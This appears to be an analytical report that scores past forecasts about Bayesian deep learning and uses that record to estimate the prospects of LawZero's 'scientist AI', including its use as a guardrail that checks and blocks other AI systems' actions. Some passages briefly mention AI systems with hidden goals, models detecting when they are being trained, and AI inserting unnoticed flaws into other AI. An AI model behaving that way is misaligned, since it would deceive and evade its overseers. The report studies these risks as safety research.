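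The effect was still present in 2025. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes networks that learned to play simple video games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures. Colder posteriors clearly did better. It also cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large amount of data, so the dispute may matter less for models trained on enormous data sets.

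It is therefore no longer reasonable to say that the Bayesian posterior is simply bad for deep networks, but an engineer in 2020 had good reason to hesitate before using it. Wenzel and colleagues' results suggested that approximating the posterior more accurately could make predictions worse. Izmailov and colleagues reported that the posterior worked well on familiar data, but they had needed 61 million passes through the training set to show this.

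### Cheaper ways to be less confident

Several other methods reduced the need for a posterior, of which temperature scaling is the simplest. The developer uses labelled data held back from training to set the temperature of the network's outputs, which is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, this cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12.7 to 4.9 points. It was much less effective on heavily distorted images, and it worsened the Brier score on altered advertising records.

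Conformal prediction has a similar weakness, since its guarantee holds only if new cases statistically resemble the old ones. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods can avoid this requirement by modelling how cases depend on time and place. That is an advantage for a hospital whose patients change over the years, if the model of the change is right.

Developers can also train a system to abstain. They can give an image classifier a "none of the above" category and train it on pictures that belong to no known class. For a chatbot, they can reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. But developers must choose the training examples in advance, and a classifier that has learned to reject cartoons may still accept an unfamiliar X-ray. Ovadia and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison partly because some depend on a known set of unfamiliar inputs.

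Ensembles approximate a posterior, so they count under the narrow reading of the forecasts. They may approximate it better than methods derived more explicitly from Bayesian principles. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ensemble's top answer matched the nearly exact posterior's on 91.5% of test images, compared with 88.8% for variational inference. If leading systems had widely used ensembles, that would have counted as a success for the forecasters. The compute ensembles require probably made this unlikely for the largest models.

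There is strong evidence that substitutes for Bayesian methods exist that need less computation and work reasonably well on data similar to the training data. The evidence that companies chose these substitutes over Bayesian methods is only moderate, because companies rarely explain such decisions. Some may have decided they could do without good uncertainty estimates.

### The forecasters' interests

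Many of the people who predicted a Bayesian future had built their careers or companies on such methods. When University of Oxford staff introduced Ghahramani's 2017 lecture, they described him as a founder of Geometric Intelligence and co-director of Uber's AI laboratory. Marcus made his claim about data as he sold Geometric Intelligence. Among the others WIRED quoted in 2017, Vigoda and Chatrath ran start-ups that used related methods, and Chris Williams had co-written the standard textbook on Gaussian processes.

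The forecasts also appeared in settings that encourage optimism. Someone writing a review article in *Nature* has to explain why the field matters, and the last chapter of a thesis usually describes what the work could lead to. A founder talking to a journalist has even less reason to dwell on what might go wrong.

Advocacy can help explain why expectations were high, but it is a weak explanation of the errors because it can't explain why the methods then performed as they did. Supporters of deep learning had careers and companies too, and their optimism turned out to be better founded. Researchers in the Bayesian field also published much of the unfavourable evidence themselves. Snoek and Sebastian Nowozin worked on both the study by Ovadia and colleagues and the one by Wenzel and colleagues. Tran, who had warned in 2018 that overconfident cars could kill, commented on several drafts of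 the Wenzel study.

### Which explanations matter most

Cost and benefit together rank as the most important explanation, because a company weighs one against the other. Forecasters' reliance on arguments from need and principle ranks lower. It may have made some forecasts too confident, but better reasoning would not have made Bayesian neural networks cheaper.

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence | What would test it |
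|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little benefit for the cost | Strong, from direct measurements | Whether developers adopt a good posterior once it costs no more than ordinary training |
| 2 | Cheaper substitutes | Moderate | Whether companies switch to Bayesian methods where the substitutes fail, as on unfamiliar data |
| 3 | Pretraining made small data less of a problem | Strong for language, moderate elsewhere | Whether Bayesian methods spread faster in fields with little relevant data for pretraining |
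| 4 | Reliance on need and principle | Strong as logic, weak as an account of what forecasters thought | Old forecasts that gave separate probabilities for need, method and adoption |
| 5 | Advocacy | Weak | Forecasts from the same years by experts with no stake in the outcome |

High compute requirements and limited benefit are the hardest explanations to separate, because the methods that need little compute tend to be crude. The Laplace approximation needs little compute, yet no frontier developer is known to rely on it, which suggests that low compute requirements aren't enough. But the approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, so its limited use is weak evidence of how much demand there would be for an accurate method that also needed little compute.

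## What does the scientist AI programme predict, and is it the same kind of claim?

Most of the claims about scientist AI are the same kind as those of 2015, because they concern what AI systems need and which method could provide it. Bengio and his colleagues describe their method in more detail than Ghahramani did, but neither they nor LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched in 2025 to build the system, appears to have given a firm date for finishing it. The design avoids some of the problems that held back Bayesian neural networks and moves others to a different part of the system.

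### How the system would work

The original design, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what, in everyday or formal language.

The world model is supposed to weight theories by Bayes' rule. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. This prior is then multiplied by the likelihood, which is higher for theories that fit the data better.

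Suppose theory A about a new drug is 3 bits shorter than theory B, which makes it eight times as probable before the trial. The trial data are four times as probable under B, so the posterior probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A implies a 3% chance that the drug harms a patient and B implies 60%, the average weighted by these probabilities is 22%, while a system that kept only the more probable theory would answer 3%.

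With realistic theories, nobody could list them all and compute this average for every question. Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, which does most of the work once, during training:

1. A neural network proposes theories, and each gets a score equal to its prior times its likelihood.
2. Training adjusts the network until it produces each theory with a frequency proportional to its score. A network trained this way is called a GFlowNet. Ordinary training could settle on one high-scoring theory, but this objective also penalises the network for missing the others.
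3. The sampled theories generate artificial examples of questions and answers.
4. A second network, the inference machine, learns from these examples to give the averaged probability directly.

Answering a question then takes little more than running the second network. For difficult questions, the system could spend longer generating explanations before answering.

The system also has to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would treat the truth of X as a hidden variable that might explain why someone wrote it, alongside other causes such as the writer's motives.

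*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revised the design. A "Predictor" assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements, and an "Explainer" suggests intermediate statements that might help. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch. The Predictor would assign probabilities to the statements in it, and the final answer would average over several such suggestions.

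### Three uses

Bengio and his colleagues want scientist AI to help researchers generate hypotheses and choose experiments, to act as a guardrail on other AI systems, and to help people work out whether they can build superintelligent AI safely.

A guardrail checks another system's proposed actions and blocks those that are too risky. The 2026 version compares the odds of a specified harm if the guardrail releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, releasing the answer raises the odds about tenfold, so a guardrail set to allow at most a doubling would withhold it.

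Small risks can still add up. Ten answers that each raised the odds by 50% would together raise them almost sixtyfold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk from each answer doesn't guarantee an acceptable total risk, and they leave the choice of a suitable risk budget to future work.

### More computation, less data

In the boldest forecast of their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they could use as large a network as they could afford and that "we will always get improvements in performance". They reasoned that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that the system can generate as many artificial examples as it needs. They expected more computing power to make their system safer as well as more accurate, but thought it made current AI systems more prone to deception.

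This guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited computation, and it doesn't show how much computation useful accuracy would take. Markov chain Monte Carlo has a similar guarantee, but it was impractical even for the small networks that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

Approximating the posterior more closely may not make the answers better either. The posterior in that experiment gave no advantage on distorted photographs, though it was a posterior over weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about scientist AI. But in 2026 Bengio and colleagues accepted the general point, writing that their target posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

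They also argued in 2025 that learning theories first "has the potential to require much less training data" than training a language model. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network, and a program given the rules can generate its own practice games. They cite Ghahramani's 2015 review for the underlying idea that describing how the world works is simpler than answering questions about it.

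Go is a favourable example because the rules are known. Bengio and colleagues note that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn its own model of the world. They hope that better probabilistic inference will change this.

### Existing models and new methods

In the short term, the team plans to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate short explanations and estimate the risk of a proposed action. In the long term, it plans to train a new system from scratch with the full Bayesian objective. The team expects much stronger safety guarantees from the new system because it wouldn't start from a model that had learned to imitate people.

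The long-term system depends on methods that are still unproven at scale. By early 2025, researchers had used them only in narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. The 2026 paper set out requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training statements, but it gave no finished algorithm for doing so and left efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

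### Statements about readiness

Bengio and LawZero have made these statements about progress and timing:

- **February 2025.** The original proposal used the terms "short term" and "long term" without giving years. Bengio and colleagues wanted to work on both parts at once, so that they would have something to offer whenever dangerous AI arrived.
- **June 2025.** Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported funding of $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers. Bengio said they would first demonstrate the method, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale.
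- **August 2025.** LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms.
- **January 2026.** Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the interview, also quoted him as increasingly confident that it could be done within a reasonable time.
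- **July 2026.** In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation announced its formal safety case and proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Two weeks later, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff. Its co-president, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year and was seeking federal money, partly for computing power.
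- **Late 2026.** In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called for a slowdown in AI development. The article describes trustworthy AI as something LawZero is still striving to develop.

These statements give no date for the system beyond "within a reasonable time", which is too vague to score. The forecast about staff could be checked in July 2027, but hiring people would not mean the system had been built.

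LawZero doesn't appear to have released a working scientist AI by late 2026, and much of its public output has been theoretical. By June 2026 its list of papers included a non-technical overview of the design and work on whether an AI model can detect that it is being trained.

### Need, method and adoption

The table classifies the main claims and pairs each with the earlier claim it most resembles. The last claim in the left-hand column comes from LawZero's July 2026 announcement, and the others come from the 2025 paper.

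| Claim about scientist AI | Type | Similar earlier claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe decisions need probabilities averaged over all plausible theories | Need | Gal: using model uncertainty "might be key" to preventing harm |
| More computation reliably improves accuracy | Method | Ghahramani: flexible Bayesian models should keep improving as data arrive |
| Learning theories first could require much less real data | Method | Marcus: his team's systems could learn from a little data |
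| Fine-tuning an existing model can produce a guardrail | Method | Gal: dropout can give uncertainty estimates from existing networks |
| Scientist AI will help researchers make discoveries faster | Adoption | Ghahramani: probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary" for scientific modelling |

None of these claims is as broad as Ghahramani's "central role" forecast. Bengio and colleagues ended their paper with a hope, not a forecast, that researchers, developers and policymakers would choose the safer path.

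### What the old and new claims share

Both sets of claims start from an argument about ideal reasoning. Ghahramani's relied on Cox's axioms and the Dutch-book theorems. Bengio and his colleagues argue that an exact Bayesian posterior is honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what people do with the answers.

The 2026 paper goes further than the older arguments, because it also covers imperfect approximations. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions:

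chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with a similar training loss, before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail has to make 100 mistakes with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

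That number is only an illustration, since one flaw in a network could cause thousands of similar mistakes. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it requires C and R to be small. The paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R was small.

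Both programmes also depend on approximate inference working at large scale. In 2015, Ghahramani called efficient inference the central challenge. It remains a challenge for Bengio and his colleagues, although they want to infer something different.

In both cases, most of the forecasters are advocates. Ten of the sixteen people who wrote the 2026 paper list LawZero as an affiliation, and the organisation needs to raise money. LawZero's commercial interest seems weaker than Marcus's was when he sold his company. Ramadori told Patriquin that LawZero would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product. But a non-profit's staff can still be too optimistic about their own method.

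### A posterior over explanations

Bengio and colleagues point out that the goal of most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian methods was a posterior over a network's weights. They instead want one network that generates many explanations. Such a network would still satisfy the narrow reading of the old forecasts, because a theory of what causes what is part of a model's structure.

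The change avoids having to keep several large networks, since a theory may be only a few paragraphs long. It may also make the prior easier to choose, because a preference for short theories is easier to understand than a prior over weights. That preference still depends on the language used to write the theories, and Bengio and his colleagues describe the choice of language as an important question.

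But the system still has to search a huge space of theories. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of 1,000 bits, and most theories about the real world would be longer than that. If the generator never finds a good theory, the inference machine will leave it out of the average and may be overconfident. Bengio and his colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories, but acknowledge that this wouldn't guarantee finding better ones.

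Judging the theories is also difficult because calculating how well a theory fits the data can be intractable, so the inference machine may have to estimate that too. A theory that is hard to compute with would then score too low. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this because the system would use chemistry for large molecules instead of unworkable equations from quantum physics. But the same effect could make the system underrate a correct theory that predicts harm, if the prediction takes a lot of computation.

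The two networks would also use ordinary point estimates for their weights. Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting errors "computational uncertainty", because more computation could reduce them. They propose putting a confidence interval around each probability and using a stricter safety threshold when the interval is wide. They cite an introduction to conformal prediction as the source for such intervals. The guarantee that conformal prediction offers is weakest on unfamiliar cases, where a guardrail matters most.

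The inference problem has therefore mostly moved from weights to explanations.

### Starting from language models

Pretraining reduced the demand for Bayesian neural networks, but it can help LawZero. Language models are trained on many causal explanations, so they may be good at suggesting theories. At the launch, Bengio said the team would use open-source models, which meant it could begin testing without first training a frontier model.

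This avoids the earlier problem for the short-term guardrail, but not for the long-term system. The team wants to train that system from scratch to keep it from learning human goals, so it would have to match models that other companies had built with much larger budgets.

The 2026 safety argument also applies better to the long-term system. It depends on dangerous Predictors being rare among randomly initialised networks. A pretrained language model isn't random, and Bengio and colleagues worry that such models may have learned to imitate human drives. A guardrail built from one would need a separate safety argument.

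They reply that a weaker safeguard may be all that is available in time, so it makes sense to develop both. That is a good reason to build the first guardrail, but the guardrail's success would be only limited evidence that the long-term method works. LawZero hasn't publicly committed to a product of the second kind. Its vice-president of development and operations, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" it would have a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

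### What a guardrail has to compete with

A company can add a guardrail to the model it already uses, whereas a Bayesian neural network usually had to replace that model. The company therefore doesn't have to choose between the most capable model and the one with the best uncertainty estimates, and the guardrail doesn't have to be better than the existing model at writing software or holding a conversation. Saine hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to integrate LawZero's method into their systems.

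The guardrail must still be able to assess what the other system is doing. If an agent proposes a complicated change to a bank's software, a weaker model may miss a security hole that the change creates. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it guards, and Bengio repeated the point when he launched LawZero. The guardrail would therefore need frontier capability after all, and would have to keep up as other companies released better models.

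They have two partial answers. The guardrail could spend extra computation on difficult cases, and it could block an action whenever the action might be harmful under a plausible interpretation of the safety rules. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an undated keynote, Bengio also argued that people could trust the system's high-confidence answers, even if it sometimes left out information it had. But a guardrail that blocks too many harmless actions will be expensive to use, and companies may prefer one that allows more actions.

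Scientist AI also has to work better as a guardrail than cheaper options, such as asking an ordinary language model to check an agent's actions or training a classifier on examples of harmful ones. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, said scientist AI "will more accurately and honestly evaluate" whether another system's actions may cause harm. The announcement that quotes him gives no test results comparing it with these alternatives.

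## How much should the record lower confidence in scientist AI timelines?

The record is a good reason to doubt that a complete scientist AI will match frontier systems by a given date. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a guardrail will work, and no reason to doubt that AI systems need better estimates of uncertainty. Some of the older forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with probabilistic methods, since deep learning researchers who predicted particular mechanisms were often wrong too.

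### The tally

| Type of claim | Reading | Met | Partly met | Not met | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need (3 claims) | Broad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Narrow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Method (8 claims) | Broad | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | Narrow | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adoption (6 claims) | Broad | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| | Narrow | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| All 17 claims | Broad | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| | Narrow | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

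Three of the claims are about need. One is that trustworthy systems must represent uncertainty, and the other two, both by Marcus, are that conversation and driving would require systems that learn from little data. Eight claims are about method. Ghahramani made five of them, on substantial advances, competitive computation, compression, automated data science and personal predictions, and Gal made two, on active learning and language. Marcus made the last, that his team could surpass deep networks, which counts as not met because no public system has confirmed it.

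The adoption claims are the "central role" sentence, the two about probabilistic programming, and Gal's three about medicine, cars and critical systems. Gal worded his as claims about need, but they count as adoption claims because the test was whether systems in regular use rely on model uncertainty. They get the same score on both readings because Gal explicitly rejected an ordinary network's output probabilities as a measure of uncertainty. The tally excludes forecasts with no clear test, such as Wang and Yeung's "increasing number of other applications" and Marcus's claim about artificial general intelligence.

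If "partly met" counts as half a success and open claims are excluded, the success rate is 40% on the broad reading and 19% on the narrow one. The broad figure is close to the 35% Mullins found for long-range forecasts in general and the 42% Armstrong and his co-authors found for Kurzweil's predictions, although their tests were different. On the narrow reading, six of the eight failed forecasts used "could" or "might", so someone who took the hedges seriously should not have been very surprised.

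### What deep learning researchers predicted

A success rate of 19% is hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison is the review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), published in the same issue of *Nature* as Ghahramani's review. Its short final section on the future of deep learning contains five forecasts. Three concern a direction, meaning what would become important or possible, and two concern a mechanism, meaning the particular technique that would achieve it.

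| Forecast | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised learning will become far more important | Direction | Met |
| Deep learning will soon have a large impact on language understanding | Direction | Met |
| Major progress in AI will come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning | Direction | Met, with little credit |
| Language systems will get much better by learning to attend to one part of a text at a time | Mechanism | Met |
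| Much progress in vision will come from networks that learn by trial and error where to look | Mechanism | Not met |

The forecast about unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, deserves the most credit. LeCun and colleagues conceded that learning from labelled examples had "overshadowed" it, and that unsupervised pretraining had proved necessary only for small data sets. They still expected unsupervised learning to matter again in the longer term, because people and animals mostly learn by observing the world, without being told the name of every object. Language models later learned in a similar way during pretraining.

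The forecast about attention came true in an unexpected way. LeCun and colleagues were writing about recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Attention improved these networks by letting them draw on the most relevant earlier words. But in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which relies on attention and has no recurrent part, and it soon replaced recurrent networks in language models.

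They expected progress in vision to come from combining convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with recurrent networks that choose where to look next. Most of it came instead from larger networks that process the whole image. Some recent chatbots can zoom in on part of an image, but this accounts for little of the improvement since 2015.

The forecast about reasoning gets little credit because "ultimately" sets no date and "complex reasoning" is broad. Still, it is hard to deny that the forecast came true. In October 2026, The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reported that OpenAI had in one day published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions.

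Around the start of 2016, the conference organiser RE•WORK asked deep learning researchers what to expect over the next five years. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, predicted much deeper models, models that learn from far fewer examples, substantial advances in unsupervised learning, and better speech and image recognition. All four had happened by early 2021, if we count models that learn from a few examples in a prompt after pretraining on a huge amount of text. These are also forecasts of direction, and some were easy.

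### Bengio's own record

Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the *Nature* review, and his laboratory helped develop attention for translation. His record is therefore partly separate from the Bayesian researchers', and on the main question of 2015 he backed the method that succeeded. A later talk is more relevant to scientist AI, because he described how he thought machines would learn to reason.

Bengio (2019) used two terms from psychology in his December keynote at the NeurIPS conference, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. He put current deep learning in System 1 and "Future DL" in System 2. He listed what current deep learning lacked, including causality, better models of the world and the ability to handle situations unlike the training data.

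The forecast of direction was right. From 2024, developers trained language models to work through problems at length before answering, and the results improved greatly in mathematics and programming. But he also proposed three mechanisms:

- **A sparse factor graph.** This is a probabilistic model in which each rule connects only a few high-level variables. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is such a rule, because it makes a confident prediction from very little information.
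- **Meta-learning of causes.** A system would learn which variable causes which by checking how quickly each hypothesis adapts after something changes. If the hypothesis is right, a single change in the world should require only a small correction to the model.
- **Loosely connected modules.** A network would consist of parts that mostly work independently and exchange information only when they need to. Bengio reported that early versions coped better with unfamiliar situations.

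No frontier system is known to depend on any of them, so all three count as "not met". But many large models divide some layers into "experts" and use only a few for each word. This loosely resembles the modules, so a generous scorer could call that one "partly met".

The official NeurIPS abstract, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, was more successful. According to it, attention and progress in deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) were beginning to make System 2 tasks possible. Developers used both to build the reasoning models of 2024 and later. Bengio thus identified some of the right tools but expected the decisive improvements to come from other methods.

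This pattern matters for scientist AI because the proposal resembles the parts of the 2019 programme that leading systems did not adopt. Both use explicit causal models, and both break knowledge into small statements that a system can recombine. Scientist AI also gives up reinforcement learning, one of the tools that worked. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio recalled showing other researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." His objection is that rewarding a system for results in the world can give it goals that nobody chose. That may be a good safety argument, but giving up reinforcement learning makes it harder to match the capabilities of today's systems.

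He has also tended to underestimate mainstream deep learning. In 2019 he described it as "still far from human-level AI" and asked whether larger data sets, larger models and faster computers would be enough, a question that can't be scored as a forecast. But in late 2026 he told CBS News that progress towards intelligent machines had gone "beyond our expectations". A forecaster who underestimates how fast mainstream deep learning advances will probably also underestimate how long it takes to catch up with it.

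### From a record to a probability

The simplest way to turn a record into a probability is the rule of succession:

chance of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of earlier attempts and s is the number that succeeded. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if all attempts share one unknown success rate, their outcomes are independent given that rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from falling to zero after a few failures.

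Four of the older claims are the closest to a forecast that a new probabilistic mechanism would power working AI systems. They are the "central role" sentence, read narrowly; the claim about probabilistic programming for machine intelligence; Gal's safety applications, taken together; and Marcus's promise to surpass deep networks. None came true. If the four were independent, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next such claim comes true at (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6, or 17%.

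The four claims were not independent. Ghahramani worked with both Gal and Marcus, and the computation needed for good approximations was an obstacle to several of the claims. If the four count as one observation because their authors formed one community, the chance is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3. All these figures are illustrative and depend a good deal on the starting assumption. Another common choice, which favours very low and very high success rates, gives 10% for four claims and 25% for one.

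The same formula can be applied to the deep learning researchers' forecasts about mechanisms. The 2015 forecast about attention succeeded, as did the forecast about the pair of tools in the 2019 abstract. The forecasts about vision and the three mechanisms in the 2019 talk failed.

| How the claims are counted | Probabilistic mechanisms | Deep learning mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim separately | 0 of 4, giving 17% | 2 of 6, giving 38% |
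| Related claims merged | 0 of 1, giving 33% | 2 of 4, giving 50% |

The merged row treats Bengio's three mechanisms from the 2019 talk as one failure. The comparison is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When each claim counts separately, the odds for a probabilistic mechanism (1 to 5) are a third of those for a deep learning mechanism (3 to 5). Merging related claims raises the ratio to a half.

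The discount specific to probabilistic methods therefore seems to cut the odds by between a half and two thirds, but ten or so claims are too few for a precise figure. Untried mechanisms have a mediocre record even with the Bayesian ones excluded, so anyone with a new idea for building AI should expect some scepticism.

### Updating a stated forecast

The rule of succession ignores everything except the record. Someone who already has a considered forecast needs a different formula, Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

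new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of this record if the new claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives scientist AI a 50% chance of matching frontier systems by some date. If probabilistic methods can work at that scale, there was perhaps a 30% chance that the past decade would have gone as badly for them as it did. If they can't, the chance was perhaps 90%. The ratio is then 1/3, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 and the forecast falls to 25%.

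A ratio of 1/3 also matches the harsher of the two comparisons with deep learning, but it remains a judgement. Applying it to Bengio's confidence could count the same evidence twice, because he knows the history of Bayesian methods better than most people and may already have taken it into account. The discount is more appropriate for an outsider who starts from an enthusiast's figure than for someone who has already weighed the failures.

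Nobody at LawZero appears to have given a probability, 50% or otherwise, of having a complete system by a particular date. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, but we can't infer a probability from that without knowing how optimistic he was before.

### Years without success

A third calculation uses time instead of claims. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of producing a frontier system that depends on a posterior over its parameters or structure, and that every value of this chance was equally plausible at the start. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

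m / (n + m + 1)

After ten years without success, the length of Ghahramani's forecast, the probability of success in the next three years is 3 / 14, or about 21%. This estimate depends heavily on the year from which the count starts.

| Starting point | Years without success | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on Bayesian neural networks, 1990s | About 30 | 9% |
| Ghahramani's decade | 10 | 21% |
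| GFlowNets, 2021 | 5 | 33% |
| The scientist AI proposal, 2025 | 1 | 60% |

The 60% is unreliable because it comes almost entirely from the formula's assumption that a yearly chance of 90% was as plausible as one of 1%, which nobody would believe about a new kind of frontier AI. That assumption matters less with a longer record. Ten years is a reasonable starting point because the proposal needs accurate approximate inference at large scale, which researchers were already trying to achieve in 2015.

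The 21% and the 25% are two rough readings of overlapping evidence. Multiplying them to get 5% would count the same decade twice.

### Does the old record apply?

The claims for scientist AI differ from the earlier forecasts in two ways that justify a smaller discount. Ghahramani and Gal mostly needed other people to adopt their methods, while LawZero intends to build the system itself. LawZero also wants a posterior over explanations instead of weights. If there is only an even chance that the old record is relevant at all, a stated 50% falls to about 38%, halfway between the discounted and undiscounted figures. Removing the discount entirely would require evidence that a search over explanations is much easier to approximate than a posterior over weights, and nobody has yet shown this at scale.

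LawZero also has more money than most of its predecessors. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for research staff, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, though the final amount is uncertain. DARPA's contract with Charles River Analytics was worth under 6 million US dollars. If LawZero's method fails, lack of money won't fully explain why. But the extra funding is more useful for testing the method than for overtaking companies that can spend far more.

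The small sample is a more serious problem, especially because the outcomes were already known when the four claims were chosen. One safeguard is to use a list made before the outcomes were known. Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Review article published in Nature on Probabilistic machine learning and AI* (November 2015) named four areas at the frontier of the field: probabilistic programming, Bayesian optimisation, data compression and automatic model discovery. On the narrow reading, these areas produced two partial successes, one failure and one claim that is still open, while one area had nothing to score. This record is less bad than that of the four chosen claims, which all failed.

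Counting the two partial successes as half a success each, alongside the four failures, gives one success in six and a 25% chance that the next claim will succeed. The sample can support a figure of roughly 10% to 33%, depending on the assumptions, but not a confident prediction that scientist AI will fail. The comparison group has a similar weakness, since the 2015 deep learning review is famous partly because deep learning succeeded.

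### Can AI speed up the research?

A decade of human research may be a poor guide to future progress if AI now does much of the research. The Economist reported in October 2026 that Anthropic claimed to have used its Claude model to find a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. It also reported that an AI system built by the Tokyo company Sakana had written a paper that passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference, a round that almost a third of the human-written papers failed.

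If AI makes LawZero's research twice as fast, the next three years count as six, and the formula gives 6 / 17, or 35%, instead of 21%. But mathematics is a favourable case for this kind of speedup because a proof can be checked. It is much harder to verify whether a guardrail recognises a new kind of harm, and training a large model still takes time and computing power.

AI tools that speed up research don't help LawZero much in a race, because its competitors have the same tools and usually get the best ones first. LawZero would also be depending on systems that Bengio distrusts. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems that design other AI could insert flaws that people would not notice. LawZero would have to check the tools' work carefully, which would use up some of the time saved.

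### The sceptics were wrong too

Neural networks are the best argument against trusting a long record of failure. Researchers had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since about 1990, but according to LeCun and colleagues, most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had largely abandoned them before the ImageNet competition of 2012. Someone applying the time formula that year, after 22 years in which the networks had not become dominant, would have given them a 12% chance of taking over the field within three years, yet they did so in less time than that.

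The changes were mostly in what surrounded the core method. LeCun and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to fast graphics processors, a simpler kind of artificial neuron, dropout, and creating extra training examples by distorting existing ones. The competition also supplied about a million labelled images. Language models that can already propose explanations could similarly help scientist AI by removing an obstacle that earlier Bayesian researchers could not overcome.

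Convolutional networks were already part of a useful product before they became dominant. By the late 1990s, a system that used one was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States. Scientist AI has no comparable product yet. One success also doesn't show that a 12% forecast was bad, because about one in eight methods given that chance should succeed. Many neglected ideas from the 1990s are still neglected, and people rarely write about them.

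The failures of sceptics such as Marcus suggest a limit on how confident anyone should be. He was an expert with a plausible argument about data, and he was proved wrong about conversation within a few years. An outsider who gives scientist AI a 1% chance would be more confident than the record justifies.

### A separate discount for each claim

People can accept some of the programme's claims and reject others, so a single discount for the whole programme would be misleading. The table applies an illustrative likelihood ratio to each of the three main claims.

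| Claim | Likelihood ratio | A stated 50% becomes | A stated 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems need to represent uncertainty | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| A scientist AI guardrail works better than cheaper checks | 1/2 | 33% | 67% |
| A complete scientist AI matches frontier systems by a given date | 1/3 | 25% | 57% |

A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. The record gives no reason to lower confidence in the claim that uncertainty matters, because the older version of that claim came true for factual question answering. The narrower claim, that safe decisions require averaging over many theories, is still unresolved, and the record gives little reason to raise or lower confidence in it.

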